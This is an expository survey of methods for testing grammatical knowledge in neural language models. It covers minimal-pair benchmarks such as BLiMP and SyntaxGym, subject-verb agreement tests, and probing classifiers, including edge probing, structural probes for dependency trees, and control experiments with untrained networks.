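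Warstadt and colleagues suspected that training data mattered more than anything else. Four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, scored almost the same. When they retrained an LSTM and another transformer, Transformer-XL, on growing amounts of text, accuracy on island effects rose by less than half a point with each doubling. They estimated that these models would need well over 10²⁰ words or word pieces to match people on the hardest phenomena. GPT-2's results already cast doubt on extrapolating that far. It had trained on roughly a hundred times as much text as the other two models, which at that rate should have added two or three points on island effects, but it scored more than twenty points higher than both.

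BLiMP became a standard test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, used it, and the organizers of the BabyLM Challenge included it in their test data. Similar sets exist for other languages. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses a German collection of 82,711 items and CLiMP, which has 16 sets of 1,000 pairs for Chinese. CLiMP covers nine phenomena against BLiMP's twelve, because Mandarin has less inflection to test.

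### SyntaxGym, and models that predict well but parse badly

The usual measure of a language model is perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts ordinary text it has not seen. For a text of *N* words it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = P(w_1, \dots, w_N)^{-1/N}.$$

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, examined whether models with lower perplexity also know more grammar. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. The researchers tested 20 combinations of model type and amount of training text on 34 suites of test sentences. The suites belong to SyntaxGym, a benchmark that groups them by the kind of processing they require.

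Their tests borrow from experiments on human reading. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", most readers take "kicked" for the main verb and stumble at "found". They stumble less if "kicked" is replaced with "forgotten", which can't be a main verb, or with "who was kicked". Using neither change, either one, or both gives four versions: the original (A), "forgotten" (B), "who was kicked" (C) and "who was forgotten" (D).

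Hu and colleagues measured the surprisal of "found" (its negative log-probability to base 2) in each sentence. A model passes if "found" is less surprising in B and in C than in A, and if the difference between C and D is smaller than the difference between A and B. A model with hypothetical surprisals of 14, 10, 9 and 8.5 bits for A to D would pass. If D were 4 bits, it would fail, because "forgotten" would make a larger difference between C and D, which were already unambiguous, than between A and B. Because a model must satisfy several inequalities at once, guessing scores about 25% on average, compared with 50% for a simple pair.

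Perplexity was a poor guide to these syntactic scores. After training on 42 million words of news, an LSTM had a perplexity of 57.1 and a recurrent neural network grammar had one of 69.6. The grammar learns from sentences with their parse trees and predicts words and structure together. It was the worse predictor, but it did clearly better on syntax on average over the four training sizes. The type of model affected the syntactic scores more than the amount of text did, at least between 1 and 42 million words.

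GPT-2, retrained on the same news text, had the lowest perplexity, 32.1, and high syntactic scores. But its vocabulary of word pieces came from the original GPT-2, which was trained on far more text. When Hu and colleagues trained versions on whole words, perplexity stayed low but the syntactic scores dropped sharply.

Gulordava and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. Across 68 LSTMs per language, models with lower perplexity tended to do better on agreement, with correlations ranging from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. The two results are compatible if perplexity is informative about agreement when comparing models of the same design but misleading when comparing different designs. In an earlier comparison by Tran and colleagues, which Marvin and Linzen cite, a transformer had slightly better perplexity than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement cases,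 which fits this reading.

### Frequent words and likely verbs

A model that had learned agreement as a general rule would apply it to any verb. Marvin and Linzen found that their LSTM was right every time with "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time with "swims", in sentences as simple as "the author swims". With reflexive pronouns, one of their models was perfect on "himself" and "themselves" and at chance on "herself". They suspected the model had learned less about rarer words. Correcting the scores for word frequency made little overall difference, and they thought a model that had properly learned grammar shouldn't need the correction.

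The LSTM had learned more than a preference for common words, even if it applied what it learned unevenly. Gulordava and colleagues compared it with a baseline that always picks the form that is more frequent in the training text. On nonsense sentences, the baseline was right 54.1% of the time in Italian and 42.5% in English, compared with 85.5% and 74.1% for the LSTM.

Newman and colleagues studied how agreement performance varies between verbs. Researchers who write templates pick a few verbs by hand, and these may not be typical. Suppose that after "the keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", but "exists" a higher one than "exist", and that the two correct forms together receive 0.7 of the probability that goes to all four. The model scores 1 on a test that uses only "be", and 0.5 on an average over both verbs. If we sample the next word from the model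 and get one of these four, it will be correct 70% of the time.

The averages answer different questions. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the model ranks the right form higher, and it measures whether the model applies the rule to any verb whatever. The model-weighted score measures how the model will behave when it generates text. For a context *c* and a set of verbs *L*, with the correct form of each verb written ℓ₊ and the incorrect form ℓ₋, it is

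$$\frac{\sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell_+ \mid c)}{\sum_{\ell \in L} \left[ P(\ell_+ \mid c) + P(\ell_- \mid c) \right]}.$$

Newman and colleagues assembled 3,562 verbs, of which about 1,000 were usable for each model. In sentences like "the bankers knew the officer smiles", BERT-large scored 0.89 with the original handful of verbs. With the larger set, it scored 0.92 when verbs were weighted by the model's own probabilities but only 0.67 when they were weighted equally, so the original test had overstated its command of the rule. In other cases the hand-picked verbs understated the model's ability. For "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the template's verbs were "like", "hate" and "love". BERT got "like" wrong, but the verbs it rated most probable there, such as "meets" and "encounters", were in the correct form.

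Some of the low scores for rare verbs may reflect the fact that the verbs can also be nouns, rather than errors in agreement. After "the officer", GPT-2 may give "experience" a high probability as a noun, as in "the officer experience is overwhelming". This explains BERT's scores less easily, since BERT's input includes the rest of the sentence.

### Templates and shortcuts

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's template-generated sentences often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. The lack of variety is more serious, because if every sentence in a set follows one pattern, a trick that works for one of them may work for all. The implausibility matters less. Warstadt and colleagues concede that "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but both sentences in the pair are equally odd, so the oddness shouldn't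 favour either.

Comparing the model with a 5-gram baseline reveals some of these tricks. The 5-gram model scored 61.2% on BLiMP as a whole, so local word sequences do not solve most of the benchmark. On irregular verb forms, however, it scored 79.5%, above Transformer-XL, so a neural model's success on those pairs is weak evidence of grammar. The baseline cannot reveal a trick such as "agree with the first noun" when the noun is far away, because a 5-gram model cannot apply it there, though a neural network could well learn it. Detecting that trick requires sentences in which it gives the wrong answer, which is why Marvin and Linzen crossed singular and plural subjects with singular and plural attractors and included sentences whose first noun is not the verb's subject.

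Some BLiMP sets test whether a model has learned that "what" requires a gap later in the sentence. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical, with a gap after "find" where the object would normally go. Replacing "what" with "that" makes the sentence ungrammatical, because "find" then has no object. Models more or less succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a required gap but failed when it had a gap that should not be there. A model that had learned the connection between "what" and its gap would handle both. Warstadt and colleagues therefore warned against drawing conclusions from any single set.

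Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, defends template-based tests on the grounds that ordinary NLP benchmarks rely on naturally occurring text and hired annotators, both of which introduce unintended biases that models learn to exploit. With a template, the researcher at least knows what varies between the two sentences in a pair.

More elaborate designs also have drawbacks. A SyntaxGym suite typically has between 20 and 40 items, compared with 1,000 in a BLiMP set, so small improvements are difficult to detect. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) also describes some of SyntaxGym's gap tests as unsuitable for left-to-right models, because the score depends on surprisal at a point where every version could still continue grammatically.

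### Does probability measure grammaticality?

Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but it was very improbable when he made it up in 1957. Many ungrammatical sentences are more probable than many grammatical ones, if only because they are shorter or use more common words. A probability threshold therefore can't separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all sentences add up to at most 1, so no more than a thousand sentences can have a probability above one in a thousand. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so any threshold above zero excludes nearly all of them.

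Minimal pairs are meant to avoid this problem by comparing two sentences that have the same length and share almost all their words. Whatever else makes one sentence improbable should make the other improbable too, so any remaining difference in probability should come from the grammar. Warstadt and colleagues say that probability can stand in for acceptability only if length and word choice are controlled. The argument is convincing for "laughs" and "laugh", but it failed for "no students" and "most students", because changing the grammar also meant replacing a rare phrase with a common one.

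The scoring method can affect results for reasons unrelated to grammar. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses the log-probability per token, which can reverse the ranking of two sentences if the tokenizer splits one verb form into two pieces. A ten-token sentence with a log-probability of −30 averages −3.0 per token, and an eleven-token sentence at −31 averages about −2.8, so the less probable sentence gets the higher score.

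Warstadt and colleagues compared whole-sentence scoring with two methods that score only the word where the acceptable sentence can first be told from the unacceptable one. The methods gave similar results when averaged over many sets, and the team kept whole-sentence scoring because it works for more phenomena. The choice did affect results for individual models and phenomena. Transformer-XL did much worse on agreement with whole-sentence scoring, because its probabilities for the irrelevant final words often outweighed a correct preference at the verb.

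A model can also prefer the correct form while giving both forms a very low probability. In the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, no model ever ranked either form of the test verb as the most probable next word. The top-ranked word was instead a frequent one that made more sense. A correct preference is still evidence about grammar, and arguably cleaner evidence, but it doesn't show what the model would write.

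Human scores also need careful interpretation. Inside object relative clauses, people chose the right verb 78% of the time and Marvin and Linzen's LSTM 84%. This doesn't mean the LSTM knew English better, because people who know the agreement rule still make errors when a sentence is hard to process. Marvin and Linzen included human judgments to compare the pattern of errors, not to set an upper limit on accuracy. The LSTM was most easily misled by nouns close to the verb, while people seemed to confuse the subjects of the main and embedded clauses.

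### Same answers, different mechanisms

A model that gives the right verb form in every test sentence might identify the subject by computing something like a parse, or it might apply several narrower rules, such as one for prepositional phrases and another for relative clauses, that together cover every sentence tested. Both strategies would get the same score. A new construction could reveal the narrower rules, and the field has made progress this way, but each new test only excludes the strategies its designers thought of. Warstadt and colleagues considered it unlikely that GPT-2 could match people on agreement without some general concept of number, but they would not rule it out without other kinds of evidence, such as tests with invented words.

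Passing a test also does not mean that the model depends on sentence structure in general. BERT makes verbs agree across relative clauses, yet shuffling the words did not change its predictions in Ettinger's experiments, which Rogers and colleagues review. A model can also fail a test despite detecting the relevant difference. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM apparently distinguished "no students have ever" from "most students have ever", but comparing whole sentences hid this.

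Goldberg's accuracy of 0.97 doesn't show which of BERT-base's layers or attention heads determine the verb's number, and he left the mechanism to future research. Researchers who intervene on the network to find that mechanism use behavioural tests to measure the effects. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, for example, manipulates three attention heads and uses SyntaxGym to test how this changes the model's handling of grammar.

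## Probing classifiers: what could be decoded from each layer

Behavioural tests do not show which layers of a network hold the information behind its answers, and researchers mostly looked for it with probes. Belinkov sets out the method in a notation that separates its parts. The model under study is a function *f* that maps an input *x* to an output *y*, and $f_l(x)$ is the representation it computes for *x* at layer *l*. The probe *g* is a second function, which researchers train separately to map that representation to a property *z*, such as a part of speech:

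$$f: x \mapsto \hat{y}, \qquad g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}.$$

A probe's score depends on the model and its training text, but also on the probe and the annotated sentences used to train it, so the score does not measure the model alone.

### A part-of-speech probe, step by step

Suppose that *f* is BERT-base and *z* is the part of speech of each word. A researcher takes a corpus with part-of-speech labels and sets some of its sentences aside for testing. She runs every sentence through the frozen model and saves the vector of 768 numbers that BERT computes for each word at one layer, such as layer 7. If BERT splits a word into pieces, she can average their vectors. The probe trains on pairs of a vector and a label, and never receives the words themselves.

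The simplest probe is linear. It has 768 weights for each label, and a label's score is the dot product of its weights with the word's vector. With 45 labels, that makes 34,560 weights. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Here is the calculation for "dog" in "the dog barks", with invented numbers, a vector of only two components, (2, 1), and three labels:

| Label | Weights | Score | Probability |
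|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.72 |
| Verb | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 |
| Determiner | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.01 |

The correct label is "noun", so training changes the probe's weights to raise that label's probability. One step of size 0.1 moves the noun weights to about (1.06, 0.03), slightly lowers the scores of the other two labels, and brings the probability of "noun" to 0.77. BERT's own weights don't change. After many such steps, the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on the test sentences. She then trains a new probe for each of the other layers and compares their accuracies.

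A probe can score well on part-of-speech tagging without using context, because many words, such as "the", nearly always have the same part of speech. Context helps with words such as "barks", which can be a noun or a verb. In one study of BERT, probes given only the input embeddings labelled 89% of words correctly, so a score of 95% would be less impressive than it sounds. Researchers have judged probe scores against several points of comparison, including ordinary word embeddings, untrained networks, human performance and systems built specially for the task.

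### From word embeddings to hidden states

Belinkov dates the approach to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary word embeddings. Until then, researchers had mostly compared embeddings by measuring how well a larger system performed with them. Classifiers for individual properties gave a more detailed comparison. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the idea to the hidden states of a translation network. That year, Alain and Bengio also proposed training linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of computer vision networks.

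Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema used probes, which they called "diagnostic classifiers", to compare two hypotheses about how a recurrent network evaluates nested arithmetic. Given 8 − (5 − 2), one strategy sets the 8 aside and works out the bracket first, so its current value after the "5" is 5. The other keeps a running total and reverses the signs inside the bracket, so its value is 3 after the "5" and 5 after the "2". They trained probes to predict each strategy's intermediate values from the hidden states, and the probes predicted the running total more accurately. Because these probes predict steps in a possible computation, we learn more from them about how the network works than we would from probes that predict a label such as "noun".

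Other groups studied vectors that represent a whole sentence. Adi and colleagues tested whether such a vector reveals the sentence's length, its words and their order. Conneau and colleagues (2018) extended this to ten tasks, which many later studies reused. Two concern the surface of the sentence: its length and which of a thousand words it contains. Three concern syntax: the depth of the parse tree, the phrases at the top of the tree, and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The remaining five cover the tense of the main verb, the grammatical number of its subject, the grammatical number of its object, whether a word has been randomly replaced, and whether two joined clauses are in reverse order.

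BERT produces one vector per token, and researchers have to combine these vectors to probe for a sentence-level property, so it is not obvious where the property is encoded. The blog post *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* traces such results back to individual tokens. In one analysis, the tokens that contributed most in the higher layers were the full stop and the separator symbol that closes BERT's input, whose vectors seem to encode their position. A probe that can recover the position of the final full stop can predict the length of the sentence, even if BERT has no representation of the sentence as a whole.

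### Edge probing

In *What do you learn from context?* (2019), Tenney, Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by probing words and phrases directly. They converted eight standard annotation tasks to one format, in which the probe receives one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label. In "Mary pushed John", for instance, it receives "pushed" and "Mary" and should predict that Mary is the one pushing. They called this edge probing because each label describes an edge in a graph over the sentence, like an edge in a dependency tree.

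The probe combines the vectors within each stretch into one, joins the results, and passes them through a small two-layer network. It receives no vectors from outside the two stretches, so it can use information from elsewhere in the sentence only if BERT has already moved that information into the vectors inside them. The annotation specifies which words make up each stretch, so the probe only has to classify the relation between the two. This is much easier than parsing, so the probe's scores are not comparable with a parser's.

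For each model the researchers trained one probe on the input embeddings alone and another on a weighted combination of all layers. Some of their F1 scores appear below, with an example of what the probe has to predict:

| Task | Example | BERT-large, embeddings only | BERT-large, all layers | ELMo, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" is a noun | 88.1 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Phrase type | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
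| Dependency label | "atmosphere" is the subject of "fun" | 80.2 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Named entity | "Disney" is an organization | 91.8 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
| Semantic role | "Mary" is the one who pushes | 76.5 | 92.3 | 90.1 |
| Coreference | "it" refers to "Disney" | 75.7 | 91.4 | 84.0 |
| Semantic proto-role | the one who pushes is aware of it | 79.6 | 85.8 | 84.8 |
| Relation between things | the pressure caused the burst | 56.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
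| Hard pronouns | "they" refers to "characters", not "audiences" | 53.0 | 61.4 | 53.5 |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual representations improve on plain embeddings mainly in syntax. The pattern is fairly clear for ELMo, whose layers added 19.0 points for core semantic roles but only 8.8 for roles like purpose and cause. Core roles, such as who pushes and who gets pushed, are closely tied to grammatical subject and object. The conclusion is harder to defend for BERT-large, whose layers added 15.2 points for dependency labels and 15.7 for coreference, which people usually count as semantic.

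Some of the semantic gains are also less impressive than they look. The largest gain is on relations between things, but a probe can guess many of the answers from the word "caused" in the sentence. When the researchers gave the embeddings-only probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it achieved more than 70% of the improvement from ELMo's layers. On the hard pronouns, BERT-large's scores ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s between runs, so the average of 61.4 is weak evidence that it can resolve them.

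"What do you learn from context?" also examined how far information travels within a sentence. Letting an embeddings-only probe use one neighbouring word on each side closed 72% of the gap between it and ELMo, averaged over the tasks. With two neighbours on each side, the probe closed 79% of the gap and matched ELMo on phrase types. So most of what ELMo adds to a word's vector comes from the words right next to it. ELMo's representations also carry information over longer distances. Its score on dependency labels was only seven points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, while the narrow-window probes' scores fell rapidly.

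In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used only linear probes and compared them with the best specialised systems. The probes were competitive on many tasks, which means that the information was easy to extract. The probes did worse on tasks that need finer distinctions, such as identifying the phrases that "and" joins. Belinkov notes that such comparisons support conclusions only about particular trained models. ELMo and BERT differ in training text as well as architecture, so BERT's higher scores do not show that transformers are better at encoding syntax.

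### The pipeline claim

Before neural networks became standard, language systems typically analyzed a sentence in stages, labelling parts of speech, parsing it, identifying names, assigning semantic roles and finally working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) claimed in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers represent these steps in the same order. They used the edge-probing tasks and measured in two ways which layers hold the information for each task.

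One measure comes from the probe's training. Each probe receives a weighted sum of all layers and learns the weights $s_0, \dots, s_L$, which add up to 1, along with its other parameters. A high weight means that the probe found that layer useful. To summarise the weights, they calculate a centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by $s_l$:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{l=0}^{L} l \cdot s_l.$$

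The other measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The first has access only to the embeddings at layer 0, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The improvement $\Delta_l$ is the F1 score of the probe that reaches up to layer *l* minus the score of the one before it. Averaging the layer numbers, weighted by these improvements, gives roughly the layer at which a typical example becomes solvable:

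$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \cdot \Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l}.$$

With invented numbers for a network of three layers, the calculation looks like this:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| F1 with this layer and all lower ones | 80 | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| Improvement | | 10 | 4 | 1 |

The centre of gravity is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.7, and the expected layer is (10 + 8 + 3) / 15 = 1.4. The expected-layer calculation leaves out the examples that the probe can solve from embeddings alone and those it never solves.

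In BERT-large, both measures put parts of speech first, followed by phrase types, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while the mixing weights for proto-roles and relations were almost even across all layers. Named entities fit this order less well, because the probes could classify many names after a single layer but kept improving up to the higher layers.

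The two measures agree much better on the order of the tasks than on which layers matter for each one. For many tasks, the scores improved most in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large's 24, but the mixing weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this difference to shallow clues in the early layers, which let a probe guess many examples, so that only the difficult ones require the later layers.

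If that is right, the expected layer depends on the test sentences as well as on BERT. Suppose the ten points gained at layer 1 in the table come from easy sentences, and another corpus has half as many of them. The gains are then 5, 4 and 1, and the expected layer rises from 1.4 to 1.6 for the same network. The tasks in the study use corpora with different proportions of easy examples, so part of the ordering may reflect how hard the datasets are.

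The order also holds only on average. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at BERT-base's lower layers classify "toronto" as a place. At higher layers, the semantic-role probes label it as the thing someone smoked, and then the entity probes switch to "organization", the correct label for a sports team. Tenney and colleagues describe this as the model revising an early decision in light of later information. But they observed only a change in the predictions of separately trained probes. To show that the semantic role causes the change in entity type, they would have had to alter the role information and check whether the entity type still changed.

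In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence for a neat division by layer and found it inconclusive. Their probing method also took account of the token's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random starting values. They found stronger regularities across these factors than across layers, so they doubted that depth best explains how BERT organizes linguistic information.

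A method that needs no linguistic labels supports a weaker version of the claim. Li fitted a probability distribution to the vectors at each layer for ordinary text and measured how improbable the vectors of odd sentences were. Grammatical errors showed up at lower layers than violations of meaning, and in RoBERTa, violations of common sense did not show up at any layer. According to Belinkov, the general tendency also proved useful to engineers. Cao and colleagues reasoned that if lower layers deal mostly with local information, a question-answering model can process the question and the passage separately in those layers and combine them only in the higher ones.

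### Looking for whole trees

An edge probe receives two connected words and predicts the label of their connection. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether BERT's representations encode the entire dependency tree, including which words are connected. They defined the distance between two words in the tree as the number of edges on the path between them, and hypothesized that words close together in the tree have vectors close together in some part of BERT's representation space.

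It would be unreasonable to expect this of the full vectors, which have to encode much besides syntax. The structural probe therefore learns a matrix *B* that projects the vectors into another space, and measures squared distance there. If $\delta = h_i - h_j$ is the difference between the representations of words *i* and *j*, the squared distance between the two words is

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = (B\delta)^T (B\delta).$$

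The matrix is the same for all words and all sentences. In "the dog barks", "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" attaches to "barks", so neighbouring words are one edge apart and "the" and "barks" are two edges apart. Suppose *B* projects the three words to the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1):

| Pair | Edges in the tree | Difference between the points | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, dog | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
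| dog, barks | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| the, barks | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |

The squared distances match the tree exactly. If "barks" were at (2, 0) instead, the squared distance between "the" and "barks" would be 4 and the probe would be off by 2. Training adjusts *B* to make such errors as small as possible over all pairs of words in about 40,000 parsed newspaper sentences, with the sum for each sentence divided by the square of its length $|s|$ so that long sentences don't dominate:

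$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{\text{tree}}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|.$$

Hewitt and Manning turn predicted distances into a tree by linking all the words of a test sentence, without loops, so that the total distance is as small as possible. Their main score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the percentage of edges in the annotated tree that this procedure recovers. If the procedure had linked "the" to "barks" rather than to "dog", the UUAS for the sentence would be 50%. Their second score, a rank correlation between true and predicted distances, also takes account of words that are far apart.

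These distances don't indicate which of two linked words is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained another matrix to make the squared length of a projected vector match the word's depth in the tree. The depth is 0 for "barks", 1 for "dog" and 2 for "the". They scored this probe partly by how often the word with the smallest predicted depth was the root.

The baselines contain information that would help a parser but should not encode trees. One links each word to the next. Another uses ELMo's word embeddings, which contain no information about context or position. A third averages the embeddings of all the words in the sentence, with weights that halve for each step away from the word in question. The last passes the embeddings through a recurrent layer with random weights.

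| Representation | Edges recovered (UUAS, %) | Distance correlation | Root identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo embeddings | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of embeddings | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
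| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

Almost half the edges join neighbouring words, so linking each word to the next gives a UUAS of about 50% without any knowledge of syntax. BERT-large's 82.5% is well above every baseline, including the random layer, whose trees were mostly simple chains with small deviations. Hewitt and Manning took their results as evidence that the models' geometry embeds entire syntax trees, which somewhat overstates the result, since the best probe still missed more than one edge in six.

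Projecting BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional vectors into more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not help the probe recover more of the tree. The probe's performance levelled off at about the same point for ELMo and BERT-base.

Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* connects the result to subject-verb agreement. In the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" is much closer to "was" than "chef" is in word order, but in the syntax tree "chef" is one edge from "was" and "store" is four. A model with access to tree distances could choose the right verb form by making the verb agree with the nearest noun in the tree. Hewitt tried four sentences with increasing numbers of attractors such as "store". The probe kept the subject and verb close together in all of them, though it made other mistakes, such as attaching "the" to a verb. He offered this as an illustration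 and did not test whether BERT uses the distances when it predicts a verb.

### Why squared distance, and does the probe find syntax?

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones and left the reason to future work. A possible reason is that ordinary distances can't represent some parse trees exactly. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each one edge from the verb and two edges from the others. With ordinary distances, the verb has to lie exactly halfway between the first two dependents. No point is then at distance 1 from the verb and distance 2 from both of them, so the third dependent can't be placed. Squared distances can represent this tree exactly, with the verb at (0, 0, 0) and the dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

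The same construction works for every tree if each edge has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. A 50-word sentence has 49 edges, so it needs 49 dimensions. A 64-dimensional space can therefore represent almost any sentence's tree exactly, which may be why larger projections brought no further gain.

A harder problem is that word meanings usually suggest the same parse tree as the syntax does. In "the dog chased the ball", a probe could link "dog" to "chased" because dogs often chase things, without any information about grammatical subjects. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, argued that no existing study had rigorously separated syntax from meaning, and that the probing literature therefore did not establish that BERT encodes syntax. They trained two syntactic probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences whose content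 words had been replaced with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", while the grammar was still recognisable from endings and function words.

For every model tested, both probes recovered less of the tree from the nonsense sentences, though in most cases they still beat the baselines. Part of their earlier success therefore came from clues from meaning. How large a part is uncertain, because the invented words were absent from BERT's training data and were split into unfamiliar pieces, which could have disrupted its representations in other ways. Gulordava and colleagues had avoided this problem in their behavioural test by building nonsense sentences from real words.

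Chi and colleagues extended the geometric approach to the names of the relations, using multilingual BERT, a version trained on many languages at once. According to *CxGBERT* (2020), they found that the model learns representations of dependency labels that largely agree with those of Universal Dependencies, even though nobody had trained it on these labels. Universal Dependencies is an annotation scheme designed to suit all languages.

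Probing for distance rather than for labelled edges leaves some room for a model to differ from the annotators. Linguists disagree about whether the noun or the article is the head of "the dog", but the two words are one edge apart either way. Belinkov describes a probe by Michael, Botha and Tenney that goes further by forming its own clusters of representations, which help to predict a broader property. Some clusters matched known categories, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and others captured distinctions that common datasets do not annotate.

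### Quality, readability, extractability or use

Belinkov found that researchers drew different conclusions from a high probing score, often without defining their terms. Some took it as a measure of representation quality. Conneau and colleagues inferred that the network stores "readable tense information". Ettinger and colleagues wrote of extractability, meaning whether a classifier can get the information out. Hupkes and colleagues came closest to a claim about use. They preferred linear probes because a more complex probe might infer features "not actually used by the network", which assumes that the network is more likely to use what a linear probe finds.

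Researchers also interpreted low scores differently. Hupkes and colleagues took them to suggest that the hidden state does not represent the property. Adi and colleagues allowed that the vector might encode it in a form that is not useful. Tenney and colleagues were more cautious about interpreting both high and low scores, and recommended combining probing with behavioural tests.

Belinkov considers extractability the easiest conclusion to defend from a probing result, as long as the claim is relative, such as that a linear probe extracts part of speech more accurately from one layer than from another. It is much harder to show that a representation is good in absolute terms, and showing that the model uses the extracted information requires intervening on the model. Hewitt's post makes a similar distinction for the structural probe. It can show that BERT encodes trees in a form the probe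 can extract, which is a narrower finding than that BERT has learned syntax.

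## Control experiments: how much of a probe's accuracy belongs to the probe

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer labels 97.2% of English words with the right part of speech. This may be because ELMo's vectors separate nouns from verbs, or because the probe learned from its training sentences which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task if the representation preserves all the information in the input.

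A probe can score well on vectors that contain no grammar. If each vector held only a word's number in the vocabulary, the probe could still learn that word 4,012 is usually a noun and word 87 usually a verb. Testing it on new sentences wouldn't reveal this, because most of the words in them also occur in the training sentences. Researchers therefore preferred simple probes, on the grounds that a complex one might have "learned the task" itself, as *Pareto Probing* (2020) puts it. However, this preference didn't specify how simple a probe had to be.

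### Untrained networks

One control is to run the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about language, so a good score must come from the input words, the architecture and the probe. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared an untrained two-layer LSTM with LSTMs trained on translation, language modelling and two other tasks. The probes, which had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, predicted parts of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours and so come close to giving a full parse.

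Zhang and Bowman also trained the probe on different numbers of sentences. The table gives accuracies for the first layer of an untrained network and of their language model trained on 63 million sentences. The baseline gives each word its most frequent label.

| Accuracy (%) | Most frequent label | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all probe data | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
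| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all probe data | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all of its labeled data, pretraining the LSTM on 63 million sentences raises part-of-speech accuracy by only three points over an untrained LSTM. When the probe is trained on 1% of that data, about 400 sentences, pretraining raises accuracy by twenty points, and the untrained LSTM does worse than the baseline.

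The untrained network does so well with plenty of data because random weights preserve information about the input. Its hidden state at "dog" is an arbitrary but fixed function of "dog" and the words before and after it, so the same phrase always produces much the same vector. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough examples memorizes these word combinations and their labels. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, for instance "I" from the state at "NLP" in "I love NLP". The untrained networks did better at this than all the trained ones. The trained networks did better at tagging even though their states revealed less about which words were nearby, which is good evidence that the probes were using more than word identity.

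Untrained networks are also a useful control for claims about layers. In most of the trained LSTMs, part of speech was easier to decode from the first layer than from the second, but this was also true of the untrained ones. The pattern may come from stacking LSTM layers rather than from anything the network learned. Anyone claiming that a model has learned to process language in a certain order should check that the order is absent before training.

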